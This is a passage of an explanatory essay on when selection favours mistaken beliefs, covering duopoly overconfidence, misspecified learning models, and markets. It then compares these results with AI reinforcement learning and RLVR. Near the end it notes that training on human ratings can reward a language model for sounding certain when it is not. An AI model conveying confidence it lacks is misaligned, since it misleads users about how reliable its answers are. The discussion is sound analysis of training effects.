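Acemoglu and Yildiz prove that when beliefs and the way agents act on them evolve together, agents in a stable population behave as though they were rational, given the information they have. Some may still hold false beliefs, but another bias cancels the effect on their behaviour. A mistaken belief can therefore work as a commitment only where the agent can't easily come to act against it. This condition holds by assumption in the evolutionary models of overconfidence, where players maximise what they believe to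 be their payoffs.

In one exception, two players both benefit from failing to notice something. Each gets 3 if both cooperate. If the first player cheats a cooperative partner, she gets either 0 or 5, with equal chances, and both players know which before they move. When it is 5, she cheats, her partner protects himself, and both get nothing. If neither could tell the two situations apart, cheating would bring her 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from cooperating, so they would cooperate every time. Acemoglu and Yildiz find that this shared failure to notice can survive selection, but only if players can see what each other perceives, because otherwise a first player who could secretly tell the difference would cheat and take the 5.

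### When there is no opponent

With b = 0, each player is in effect working alone. A realist produces 30 and earns 900, while an optimist with a bias of 12 produces 36 and earns 864. Her mistake lowers her earnings by 36, the same amount as when it was hidden, because nobody responds to it in either case.

Acemoglu and Yildiz prove that, for solitary decisions in general, if agents act on their beliefs, selection keeps only perceptions that lead to the same choices as accurate ones. Commitment has no benefit when there is nobody to influence. Under their result, false beliefs can still survive if they don't change the choice, like the cook's belief about salt.

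An agent who mostly works alone can still benefit from some optimism if her bias is the same in every situation. Heifetz and Spiegel calculate which bias wins when a given share of situations involves no opponent. If that share is nine tenths and b is 1 in the rest, the population converges to a bias of 1.32. The result is the same when players always have opponents but see biases in only a tenth of matches. If she could be realistic when alone and optimistic when facing an opponent, selection would favour that combination instead.

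Selection can remove a mistake only if a rival chooses better, and a more accurate model doesn't guarantee better choices. Fudenberg and Lanzani, in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study agents who face no opponents and learn from data left by the previous generation. A wrong model can persist if newcomers whose model fits the data better take an action that leads to worse outcomes.

### Large anonymous markets

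A small trader in a large, anonymous market is closer to the solitary producer than to the duopolist. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, shows that markets can drive out traders who make inaccurate predictions if all traders discount the future at the same rate and choose how much to save.

Betting on a fair coin shows how this happens. Two traders start with equal wealth, and in each round they divide all of it between claims that pay on heads and claims that pay on tails, in proportion to the probability they give each result. A trader who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth would bet this way. The first trader knows the coin is fair, and the second thinks heads has a 70% chance. Whatever the claims cost, heads multiplies the second trader's wealth relative to the first's by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and tails by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.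 After one head and one tail, her relative wealth is 84% of what it was. After 20 rounds with ten heads, she has about 17% as much as the first trader, and after 100 rounds with 50 heads, about one six-thousandth.

This can happen without anyone outwitting her. Telling the other traders about her bias wouldn't help her, because she is too small a trader for it to change what they do. Kyle and Wang's overconfident speculator could profit from his bias because he had only one informed rival, who adjusted to his trades.

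The market selects for patience as well as accuracy. If the mistaken trader reinvested 95% of her wealth each round and the accurate one only 85%, the mistaken trader would eventually own almost everything. Blume and Easley find that discount factors, which measure patience, help determine who survives in any allocation where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Sandroni also cites Blume and Easley's 1992 result about traders who all follow the same savings rule. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of the next period's outcome end up with all the wealth, but if nobody does this, the richest traders need not be the most accurate.

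### Overconfident traders in the laboratory

In *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, Wang, Friedman and Bowen ran 20 sessions in which groups of eight people traded an asset worth either 100 or 300 points. Before each round of trading, every trader saw two balls from a hidden bag, whose colours gave a clue to the asset's value. They counted a trader as overconfident if she valued the asset more extremely than her clue justified. This is overprecision rather than own-effectiveness bias, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the evolutionary models.

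Overconfidence reduced profits most when some traders had better clues than others and nobody knew how good the others' clues were. Among experienced traders in those sessions, each point by which a valuation was too extreme was associated with a loss of about 4.3 points of profit. Overconfidence appears to have done less harm in two other settings, one where traders knew about the mix of good and poor clues and one where everybody had poor clues. Wang and colleagues report that it raised experienced traders' profits in both, but their regression measures these effects relative to the first setting. Adding the coefficients together gives a gain of about 0.7 points in one and a loss of about 1.4 in the other, which is weak evidence that overconfidence raised profits.

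This is roughly what the theory predicts for a market in which traders can see bids, asks and past prices but not each other's beliefs. According to Wang and colleagues' review, several studies of real and experimental markets find that overconfidence reduces trading profits, while a few suggest that it increases them.

Traders were still overconfident after trading about how their profits would rank, the only kind of overconfidence the researchers could measure both before and after. But the experiment hardly tests whether markets eliminate overconfident people. Every round started with a new allocation of the asset and free credit, so a trader who lost money had as much influence in the next round as anyone else. In Sandroni's markets, mistaken traders lose influence because they lose wealth. The closest the experiment came to selection was inviting only people with above-average results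 to the sessions for experienced traders.

### Conditions for a mistaken belief to be favoured

Selection does not remove a belief that never changes what an agent does. If a mistaken belief does change behaviour, selection can favour it because of how other agents respond, provided all the conditions below hold. Without such a response, the mistake normally lowers fitness, and selection removes it if a rival makes better choices. The exceptions are small groups in which only relative results count and populations in which similar agents tend to meet each other, where a mistake can spread even when it is hidden from other agents.

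1. The agent acts on the belief and can't easily learn or evolve to act against it.
2. What other agents do affects its payoff.
3. Those agents can detect the belief, or the behaviour it causes, early enough to respond, and they do so often enough for a mistake of that size.
4. Their response helps the agent. Whether it does depends on the game: optimism brings a helpful response in the duopoly but a harmful one in an arms race.
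5. The benefit of their response is greater than the cost of the agent's own distorted choices, which usually limits selection to moderate mistakes.
6. The agent goes on holding the belief despite the evidence of its own results.

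## Agents that learn from data but hold the wrong model

The duopoly optimist never changes her mind about a. A firm that studies its own sales can also keep a mistake like hers, which selection could then favour, if its model is misspecified. More data just makes such a firm surer of a wrong hypothesis, as with the gambler who won't consider that a coin might be fair.

Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis fits by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For each possible outcome, they multiply the true probability by the natural logarithm of (true probability ÷ probability under the hypothesis), and add up the results. The total is zero for the truth and positive for anything else. For a fair coin, the divergence per toss is 0.020 for the gambler's 60% hypothesis and 0.087 for his 70% hypothesis. The difference accumulates, so 100 tosses with 50 heads are about 800 times as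 probable under the 60% hypothesis as under the 70% one. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on whichever of the available hypotheses have the smallest divergence.

Unlike the gambler, whose beliefs don't affect how the coin lands, a firm influences the data it learns from, because its beliefs determine what it does and so what it observes. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016 to handle such cases. In this equilibrium, each agent takes the best action given its beliefs, and it believes only those hypotheses that, of the ones it considers, best fit the data the agents' actions produce. These beliefs can be wrong, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires correct ones.

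Fudenberg and Lanzani discuss an example from Esponda and Pouzo in which a worker mistakes a progressive tax for a flat one. Suppose, for example, that when she earns z thousand pounds, she pays z²/200 thousand in tax, and the effort is as bad for her as losing another z²/200 thousand. Her best choice is to earn 50, which is worth 25 to her after tax and effort. But if she earns 50, she pays a quarter of it in tax, concludes that the rate is 25% on every pound, and decides to earn 75. At 75 she pays 37.5%, so she cuts back to 62.5. She eventually settles at about 66.7, where she pays a third of her income in tax, because 66.7 would be the best amount to earn if the rate were a flat third. This is worth only 22.2 to her after tax and effort, even though her model predicts her tax bill perfectly.

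### Models as inherited traits

He and Libgober ask which models survive when agents learn in this way and also face opponents. Agents inherit a model, meaning a set of hypotheses, but work out for themselves which hypothesis in it fits best. A model with only one hypothesis is a fixed bias, like the optimist's. Their test of a model has three steps:

1. Nearly everyone in a society, the residents, holds one model, and a few entrants hold another. Agents meet at random, and each can tell which group an opponent belongs to.
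2. Beliefs and behaviour settle down. Each group adopts the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, averaged over all its matches, and plays what that hypothesis implies is the best response to each kind of opponent.
3. Real average payoffs decide the result. The residents' model is stable if they earn at least as much as the entrants in every such equilibrium once entrants are rare enough. It is fragile if they earn less in every one. If residents win in some equilibria and lose in others, the outcome depends on which equilibrium the society happens to be in.

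He and Libgober illustrate the test with a duopoly that is the same as the optimist's except for random noise in the price. The price exceeds the cost of a unit by 60 − r × (total output), plus the noise, and the true slope r is 1.

The entrants are certain about the slope but may be wrong. They learn the intercept, which is really 60, from the prices they see. An entrant who believes the slope is s ends up producing 60/(2s + 1) against a resident, who responds to the entrant's actual output.

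| Slope she believes in | Intercept she infers | Her output | Resident's output | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 78.75 | 15 | 22.5 | 337.5 |
| 1 (correct) | 60 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 49.5 | 24 | 18 | 432 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 30 | 15 | 450 |
| 0.25 | 22.5 | 40 | 10 | 400 |

An entrant who believes the slope is 0.5 thinks an extra unit lowers the price half as much as it really does, so she produces more. Total output is then 45 and the price is 15 above cost. From these figures and her assumed slope, she infers an intercept of 37.5. This is far too low, but at the output she observes it cancels out her error about the slope, so her data from playing against residents are consistent with her model.

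Her 450 is the most that any entrant could earn against correct opponents. A firm would earn the same if it could commit to an output before its rival responded, which economists call the Stackelberg payoff. Believing in a slope of 0.9 would earn her only 413. If entrants' errors are always small, the largest available error therefore earns the most, but believing in a slope below 0.5 would earn her less than 450.

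Because she learns, the bias produced by her one wrong assumption also changes as her model spreads, which a fixed bias cannot do. When entrants are rare, what she infers leads her to respond to residents exactly as an optimist with a bias of 15 would, which is the best bias against realists. If her model takes over, firms that share it infer an intercept of 36 and act like optimists with a bias of 12, the bias that a population of fixed optimists converges to. At every stage in between, she earns more than a firm with the correct model, so selection in this game favours her model until it takes over.

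She has an advantage because her model rules out the true slope. If it had allowed a wider range of slopes, including the true one, she could have learned the truth, produced 20 and earned 400 like everyone else. He and Libgober point out that in games like this, where agents know what their opponents do, a correct model is never fragile against a model that contains all its hypotheses and some others.

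### The illusion of control

Another entrant also reaches 450. She believes that the price depends only on her own output. If she produces x, she expects the price to be 30 − x/2 above cost, which makes 30 her best output whatever her rival does. Psychologists use the term "illusion of control" for the belief that one controls outcomes that partly depend on others. She is wrong about what causes the price, but her forecasts against residents are correct, because a resident responds to x by producing (60 − x)/2, which makes the price 30 − x/2 above cost.

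This entrant never adjusts, which lowers her profits when her type becomes common. Two such firms that meet produce 30 each, which pushes the price down to cost, and they earn nothing. A resident who meets one produces 15 and earns 225. The type therefore spreads only until it makes up 2/11 of the population, or about 18%. He and Libgober's test is whether a few entrants can gain a foothold, so a model can pass it without taking over the population.

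A firm that faces only one kind of market could manage with such a fixed belief. This is harder when agents face several situations with different payoffs and the best commitment varies between them. He and Libgober's main theorem, which has two parts, covers this case.

- If agents with the correct model fall short of the first-mover payoff in at least one situation, some wrong model makes theirs fragile, however likely each situation is. This requires finitely many situations and strategies, a unique best commitment in each situation, a clear best response to it, and outcomes that let agents tell the situations apart.
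- Under a further condition, there is a mix of situations in which no entrant with a single fixed belief makes the correct model fragile. To check the condition, list for each fixed way of responding the worst payoff it could end up with against a correct opponent in each situation. No weighted average of these lists may match what correct agents earn in every situation at once.

When both parts apply, a wrong model can reliably beat the correct one only if its holders learn from data.

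The paper's example has two equally likely situations and three strategies. Each entry below gives the row player's chance of winning a prize worth 1, then the column player's.

| Situation A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.11 |
| **2** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| **3** | 0.11, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 |

| Situation B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
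| **1** | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.12, 0.4 |
| **2** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.14, 0.55 |
| **3** | 0.4, 0.12 | 0.55, 0.14 | 0.4, 0.4 |

In A, the best symmetric equilibrium is for both players to play 2, which gives them 0.3 each. A player who committed to an action first would also get at most 0.3. In B, the best symmetric equilibrium is for both players to play 3, which gives them 0.4 each. But a player committed to playing 1 would get 0.5, because her opponent's best response is 2. Residents with the correct model average 0.35 over the two situations if they play these equilibria.

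The successful entrant has two hypotheses, and both involve an illusion of control. Under the first, strategies 1, 2 and 3 win with chances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, whatever the opponent does. Under the second, the chances are 0.5, 0.14 and 0.4. Against an opponent who responds correctly, the first set gives her true chances in A and the second gives her true chances in B. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020), an earlier draft of the paper, traces how experience leads her to the first hypothesis in A and the second in B. If she believes the second hypothesis while she is in A, she plays 1, a resident responds with 3, and she wins 10% of the time instead of the 50% she expected. The first hypothesis explains this better, so she switches to it and plays 2. If she starts with the first hypothesis in B, she plays 2 and wins only 14% of the time, so she switches to the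 second and plays 1. She ends up winning 30% of the time in A and 50% in B, an average of 40%.

An entrant with one fixed belief can't tell the two situations apart, so she has to treat strategy 3 the same way in both. If she thinks the best response to 3 is 3, she and a resident may both play it in both situations, which gives her 0.2 and 0.4, an average of 0.3. If she thinks the best response is 2, she may get 0.14 in B and can't get more than 0.3 in A. If she thinks it is 1, she may get 0.1 in A and can't get more than 0.55 in B. In every case there is an equilibrium in which she averages less than 0.35.

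Learning matters here because the situations are so different. If the duopoly's true slope were 1 in half the situations and 1.001 in the other half, a fixed belief would do almost as well as one that adapts. The theorem also doesn't explain how anybody would come to hold the winning model, which He and Libgober designed for the purpose. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't explain which errors appear.

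Learning can even reverse which mistake is profitable. The earlier draft considers firms that each get a private clue about demand before deciding how much to produce. Some entrants overestimate how similar their rivals' clues are to their own. When such a firm gets good news, it assumes that its rival did too and will produce a lot, so it limits its own output. If it already knows how strongly output affects the price, this mistake costs it money against correct rivals. But if it has to learn this from past prices, it finds them higher than it would expect from the large output it imagined. It concludes that output hardly affects the price, so it produces more. This second effect outweighs the first, and the same mistake raises its profit.

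### A bias that is weak when rare and strong when common

When biases are fixed, how well one type does against another doesn't depend on how common each type is. A learner's beliefs depend on whom she usually meets, so her behaviour towards the same opponent can change as the mix of types changes. He and Libgober show that this can produce what they call a stability reversal, in which agents with model A do better than agents with model B against both kinds of opponent when A dominates the population, but agents with B do better on average when B dominates.

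The paper's example is a game in which two players each invest 1 or 2. On average, each unit earns the player who invests it the total the two invest, and investing 2 rather than 1 costs 5.5. These figures are one choice that meets the paper's conditions. If both invest 1, they get 2 each, and if both invest 2, they get 2.5 each. If only one invests 2, she gets 0.5 and the other gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and players with the correct model always invest 1.

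Players with the wrong model think that a unit earns b × (total investment) − 6, and they estimate b from results. In fact, b is 1 and nothing is subtracted, so they have to overestimate b to fit the results. They infer that b is 3 when total investment is 3, and that it is 2.5 when total investment is 4.

When these players are rare, they mostly meet correct players, who invest 1. They infer that b is 3, which makes investing 2 look worthwhile against anyone, and they earn 0.5. When they are common, they mostly meet one another, invest 2 and infer that b is 2.5. At that value, investing 2 still looks worthwhile against an opponent who invests 2 but not against one who invests 1, so they cooperate with each other but not with correct players.

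| | Correct players common | Mistaken players common |
|---|---|---|
| Correct against correct | 2 | 2 |
| Correct against mistaken | 3 | 2 |
| Mistaken against correct | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mistaken against mistaken | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the first column, the correct players do better against both kinds of opponent. In the second, the correct players earn 2 from nearly all their matches, while the mistaken players earn 2.5. So even if the mistaken players did badly in a small trial, selection might not remove them once they were established. He and Libgober prove that two fixed biases can't produce this kind of reversal. A model also can't produce one against players who know the game if its holders believe that an opponent's action never affects their best choice, as in the illusion of control.

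### Mistakes about what opponents will do

In the examples so far, agents know what their opponents do but misjudge the consequences. He and Libgober also consider the opposite case, where agents mispredict their opponents. In one version of the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop, for at most six turns in total. Each decision to continue raises their combined payoff by 1, but if the opponent stops on the next turn, the player who continued gets 1.5 less than if she had stopped. If both players predict each other correctly, the first player stops immediately and both get nothing.

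A coarse reasoner assumes that her opponent has the same chance of stopping on each of his turns. She estimates from experience that this chance is a third, but he actually continues until near the end. Her estimate makes continuing look worthwhile until the last turn. The table shows average payoffs when players are equally likely to move first or second and continue for as long as they can in equilibrium.

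| | Against a correct player | Against a coarse reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| A correct player earns | 0 | 3.25 |
| A coarse reasoner earns | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Each type does better than the other when it is rare, so neither can take over. With these numbers, the population settles at 62.5% coarse reasoners. In a more competitive variant, where a player always gets nothing if the opponent stops, correct players do better whatever the mix.

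Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, study mistaken beliefs about opponents without asking whether anyone's data would support them. Each player has a rule that turns what the opponent really does into what she thinks he does, and she responds to what she thinks. In a biased-belief equilibrium, neither player could raise her real payoff by having a different rule. Every game has such an equilibrium in which one player believes the same thing whatever her opponent does, while the opponent's beliefs are accurate. The first player then gets the same advantage as if she had moved first. In the duopoly, for example, one firm produces 30 because it is convinced that its rival will produce nothing, and the rival cuts back to 15.

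Heller and Winter find that wishful thinking is the typical distortion in games where more effort by one player helps the other. Each player believes the other contributes at least as much as he really does. In the shared garden, a neighbour who overestimates how much the other will do works less herself, as did the pessimist who undervalued her own hours. The same advantage can therefore come from quite different false beliefs. Heller and Winter don't require beliefs to fit the evidence, so they have to restrict the permitted distortions in other ways. Otherwise, a very wide range of outcomes would count as equilibria in many games.

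### When no opponent responds

He and Libgober find that if an agent's payoff doesn't depend on anyone else's action, no wrong model makes the correct one fragile, whether or not its holders learn. Their result compares long-run payoffs, not learning speed. In an earlier draft, He and Libgober note that Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii have compared how efficiently agents learn under different wrong models. Frick, Iijima and Ishii find that agents who know how their data arise reach the truth faster than agents with a wrong model, but that agents with a correct model who are unsure how their data arise can be slower.

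Errors can last even when nobody rewards them. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's model, each generation inherits its predecessors' models and data but not their conclusions, and models that lead to better actions become more common. Occasionally a few agents, called mutants, start to consider hypotheses that their model had excluded. An equilibrium resists these mutations if behaviour can return to what it was before.

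In one example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 42 − 4 × price, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The seller doesn't know this and assumes the intercept is between 33 and 40 and the slope between 3 and 3⅓. Neither range contains the true value, which is 42 for the intercept and 4 for the slope.

If everyone charged 2, sellers would see average sales of 34. An intercept of 40 and a slope of 3 would fit that average exactly and imply that charging 10 brings in 100, so sellers would switch to 10. If everyone charged 10, they would see poor sales and switch to 2. In equilibrium, some sellers therefore charge 2 and others charge 10. All of them believe that the intercept is 40 and the slope 3⅓, which makes the two prices look equally good. The share who charge 2 can be anything from 87.5% to about 97.2%.

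Suppose 97.2% of sellers charge 2, so that average revenue is 66.7. A few sellers then widen both ranges very slightly, which Fudenberg and Lanzani call a local mutation. Almost all their data come from the low price, where sales are a little higher than they expected, so they improve the fit mainly by raising the intercept. This makes the high price look better, so they all charge 10 and earn 20. Their model fits the data better than the old one, but it dies out because it leads them to a worse price. If only 90% of sellers had charged 2, the poor sales at the high price would have had more weight. The mutants would have raised the slope instead, charged 2 and earned 68, against an average of 63.2, and their model would have spread.

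Mutants may also drop one assumption completely and keep the rest, which is called a one-hypothesis mutation. In the equilibrium at 97.2%, sellers who drop the upper limit on the slope raise their estimate of the slope, charge 2 and do better than everyone else. Sellers who instead drop the upper limit on the intercept switch to charging 10 and do worse. Whether the error survives therefore depends on which assumption sellers drop.

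Selection does not favour an error that persists in this way. A seller who knew the true demand curve would always charge 2 and earn 68, more than the 66.7 her rivals average. The old model survives only because no seller with the correct one enters the market and the nearby alternatives are worse. By contrast, the duopolist who believes the slope is 0.5 earns more than rivals who have the correct model.

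The example also shows that a better fit to the data need not lead to a better result. Sellers who believed that the intercept was 39 would explain the data less well but would always charge 2. Massari and Newton (2022) make the general point in *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option* that when every available hypothesis is wrong, beliefs and actions that are consistent with each other usually maximise neither the fit to the data nor the payoff.

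### Errors about actions never taken

The worker who mistakes a progressive tax for a flat one sees no evidence against her belief, because she always earns 66.7. Her belief correctly predicts the result of what she does, but not what would happen if she did something else. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that such an equilibrium resists every mutation, even one that adds the truth to the hypotheses agents consider. Mutants who consider the truth find that it fits what they observe no better than their existing belief does, so they may keep acting as before.

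A buyer can fall into the same trap. In a simplified version of Fudenberg and Lanzani's example, each seller owns a good worth 1, 2 or 3 to them, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and asks for exactly that much. Every good is worth 3.1 more to the buyer than to its seller. The buyer names a price, pays it if the seller asks for no more than that, and learns a good's value only if she buys it. She mistakenly thinks that a good's value is unrelated to the seller's asking price.

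If she bids 2, she buys two thirds of the time, and the goods she gets are worth 4.85 to her on average. Her average gain is 1.9, as she expects. She thinks that bidding 3 would get her more goods of the same average quality, for a gain of 1.85, so she doesn't try it. But the sellers who accept 3 but not 2 have the best goods, so bidding 3 would bring her 2.27. She could bid 2 for ever without seeing a surprising result. Selection can't remove her mistake until somebody bids 3. The same problem can affect AI systems whose training never leads them to try an alternative.

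Selection can act more on errors about actions that agents do take. In one of Fudenberg and Lanzani's cases, which also comes from Esponda and Pouzo, an instructor has a mistaken belief about her own effectiveness. She watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, and her comments have no effect. However, she is sure that without her comments, students would do as well the second time as the first. Poor performers tend to do better the second time because they were unlucky the first time, and good performers tend to do worse, so she concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm.

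She also dislikes criticising good work, and the better the work, the more she dislikes it. At a certain strength of this dislike, she criticises 84% of students, although only half performed below average. This equilibrium doesn't resist local mutations. Instructors who allow for a slightly weaker link between the two performances fit their data better. They also attribute less improvement to criticism, so they criticise less often. That raises their real payoff, and their model spreads. Unlike the seller, the instructor can adjust her behaviour by small amounts, and here small corrections improve it.

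Mutants can overturn an old belief even when they do badly, if their actions produce evidence that others can use. Fudenberg and Lanzani give the example of thalidomide, which doctors already used to treat insomnia. A new idea about morning sickness led them to give it to pregnant women, which severely harmed their babies. The disaster led to the discovery that the drug stops blood vessels from growing, and doctors later used it successfully against myeloma, a cancer whose growth depends on new blood vessels.

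Errors of this kind are therefore harder to sustain where people take many different actions. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that a closed group whose members all want the same thing is more likely to keep a false belief, because they all take the same action and learn only about that one. If the buyer's tastes varied enough for her to bid 3 on some days, she would at least see what the most expensive goods were worth. Where agents' circumstances vary so much that they take each available action at some point, a harmful error can't resist mutants whose model includes the truth.

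## How AI training differs from evolutionary selection

Selection in the economic models acts on whole agents, whereas reinforcement learning acts on the behaviour of a single system. The two processes are identical in one simple case, which is the best starting point for working out which results about mistaken beliefs carry over to AI.

### The replicator equation and the policy gradient

The standard description of selection is the replicator equation:

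growth of a type's share = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

When a tenth of the duopolists are optimists, for example, the optimists earn 432 on average, compared with 390 for the whole population, so they become a larger share of it.

A system trained by reinforcement learning has a policy, which gives the probability of each action it might take. In a softmax policy, every action has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Policy-gradient training changes the scores in whichever direction raises the average reward fastest. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write out the update for a single repeated decision:

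change in an action's score = step size × its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

This is close to the replicator equation, but the probability counts twice, once in this formula and again because raising a score raises a probability in proportion to its current size. The natural gradient removes the extra factor because it measures a step by how far it moves the probabilities rather than the scores. According to *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), the update then becomes multiplicative weights, a classical rule that multiplies each action's probability by e^(step size × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Hennes and colleagues note that this rule is the replicator equation in discrete steps.

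Suppose a model can approach a type of problem with method A, which works 60% of the time, or method B, which works 40% of the time. The table shows how one update with a step size of 1 changes the share of attempts that use A.

| Share using A before | After a natural-gradient (replicator) update | After an ordinary policy-gradient update |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 10.3% |
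| 1% | 1.22% | 1.004% |

The ordinary policy-gradient update is slow to make a good action more likely when the policy rarely takes it. Hennes and colleagues show this in a coin-matching game where the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the time the opponent switches, the policy-gradient learner has almost stopped playing tails, and it takes a long time to start again, whereas a learner using multiplicative weights recovers quickly.

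Training can make a mistaken belief more common relative to an accurate one that earns the same reward, if the mistaken belief was more common at the start. Under the replicator equation, two types with equal payoffs stay in the same ratio. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as a mixture of fixed policies and lets training change only their weights. It proves that under the ordinary gradient, if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead. Suppose a model is overconfident in 60% of its attempts, realistic in 30% and careless in 10%, and only the careless attempts fail. By the time careless attempts fall to 1%, the replicator equation would give 66% overconfident attempts and 33% realistic ones, while the ordinary gradient would give 79% and 20%.

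### What changes in a large network

RLVR also relies on comparisons with an average. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model attempts one problem several times and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, so a pass is 0.75 above average and a fail is 0.25 below it. The algorithm rescales these differences and applies each one equally to every token in the attempt. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) likens the result to fine-tuning in which correct responses count positively and incorrect ones negatively.

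The economists' realists and optimists are separate agents, whereas a developer usually trains a single language model, and the competition is among the different things that model might do. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this an equivalence between a policy and a population, with the probability of an action corresponding to a type's share of the population. A more accurate belief can therefore displace a mistaken one only if the model sometimes acts on the accurate one. If all eight attempts rest on the same mistake and all pass or all fail, there is no difference to learn from, as with the buyer who always bid 2.

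Training also assigns credit differently. In Heifetz and Spiegel's model, each agent had a single bias and selection acted on its average payoff, so some optimism could survive even if agents mostly worked alone. RLVR compares attempts at the same problem, so gains on one kind of problem don't offset losses on another. A network that can tell the two kinds of problem apart can learn to act boldly on one and cautiously on the other. A single bias is therefore less likely to survive across all its tasks just because it helps in a few.

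Finally, He and Libgober's agents carry an inherited model, whereas a network doesn't store each belief as a separate unit. The weights that determine a system's estimate of its chances also affect many of its other outputs. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) studies how an update on one training example shifts the model's predictions on others. Rewarding correct answers in algebra might therefore make a model more confident about chemistry, even though no reward depended on its beliefs about chemistry. A belief can spread or disappear in this way without selection acting on it.

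### Why reward constrains actions and not beliefs

Suppose an agent accepts a task whenever it thinks its chance of success is above 50%, and its true chance is 70%. It accepts the task, does the same work and gets the same reward whether its estimate is 70% or 99%, so training on that reward can't correct the overestimate. But an estimate of 40% would make the agent turn the task down and lose the reward.

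Varying the stakes would expose the overestimate. If a success earns 1, a failure loses c, and declining earns nothing, then accepting is worthwhile when the chance of success is above c/(1 + c). The table gives the average result for agents that follow this rule, all with a true 70% chance of success.

| Loss from failing | Estimate needed to accept | Agent estimates 70% | Agent estimates 80% | Agent estimates 99% |
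|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Accepts: 0.4 | Accepts: 0.4 | Accepts: 0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | Declines: 0 | Accepts: −0.2 | Accepts: −0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | Declines: 0 | Declines: 0 | Accepts: −2 |

An error lowers the agent's average payoff only when the estimate needed to justify attempting a task lies between the true chance of success and the agent's estimate. With these three stakes, an estimate of 92% would do exactly as badly as one of 99%. The stakes have to vary more finely to penalise every error. If the estimate needed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the gain from success and the loss from failure always add up to 1, an error reduces the average payoff by half the square of its size. Overestimating by 10 percentage points then reduces the payoff by an average of 0.005 per task, and overestimating by 29 points reduces it by 0.042.

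Most RLVR is at the other extreme. A wrong answer earns the same zero reward as no answer, so c is 0 and a model should attempt any problem it has some chance of solving, whether it puts that chance at 1% or 99%. The belief could still matter within the attempt, for instance if an overconfident model skips checking its work and fails more often. Training would then reward checking, but the model might learn to check its work without becoming less confident.

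Varied stakes likewise put pressure on the agent's decision to accept or decline. Training could correct that decision by making the agent warier of losses without changing its estimate.

### Which kinds of training meet the conditions

The table compares the main kinds of outcome-based selection in AI with the conditions under which other agents' responses can make a mistaken belief advantageous. Population-based training trains many networks in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest.

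| Kind of selection | Who can respond to the belief? | Would the response help the system? | Would the system keep acting on the belief? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | Nobody: the check is a fixed program | – | Yes, if that costs no reward | Tolerated where it doesn't affect results, otherwise removed if better attempts occur |
| Human ratings | Raters, who see only what the model writes | Yes, if they prefer confident answers | Not necessarily: it can learn the tone alone | Favours confident wording, with or without the belief |
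| Self-play in games such as chess and Go | The opponent, through the moves | No: what helps one side harms the other | Only until training corrects the moves | Removed where opponents exploit it |
| Population-based training | Other members, if they play one another | Depends on the game | Partly: copies inherit it but go on learning | Depends on the game and on how members are ranked |
| Choice among finished models | Customers and competitors | Yes if confidence wins business, no if failures lose it | Yes, while the weights stay fixed | Any of the three |

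Nobody can say for a whole category of training whether the benefit of a mistaken belief would outweigh the harm from the system's own distorted choices. An AI system can hold on to a belief despite the evidence more easily than a firm can, because training only on rewards never requires a network to reconcile its estimates with its past results.

Human ratings look like the most promising case for the economists' result because raters respond to apparent confidence, but training on them can directly reward a language model for writing "I'm certain" when it isn't. The optimist in the duopoly benefited from her belief only because she acted on it. Ratings instead select for a signal of the belief, and in the terms of Acemoglu and Yildiz's argument, a model can give that signal without holding the belief.

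Self-play has adapting opponents, which RLVR lacks, but its best-known successes are in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If an opponent in such a game detects a mistake and responds in its own interest, the response cannot benefit the mistaken player. Strictly competitive games are therefore exceptions to the theorem that some bias is nearly always advantageous. This exception does not cover games that combine cooperation and competition.

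In population-based training, whether selection favours mistaken beliefs depends largely on how the networks are ranked. If a few dozen networks play one another and only the best survive, a network can gain by harming its rivals more than itself. A hidden mistake that leads a network to do this could therefore spread in a small group.

Of the ways AI systems are selected, choosing among finished models most resembles the evolution of whole types. A developer may train several versions and release the one with the best test results, and customers then decide which companies' models they use. The chosen model keeps all its beliefs, including errors that the tests didn't check for. Its weights don't change between conversations, so it can't easily be trained during a negotiation to stop acting on a belief. A company that picks such a model to bargain for it is like the owner who hires an optimistic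 manager, provided the other side knows what the model is like.

### What the economic models leave out

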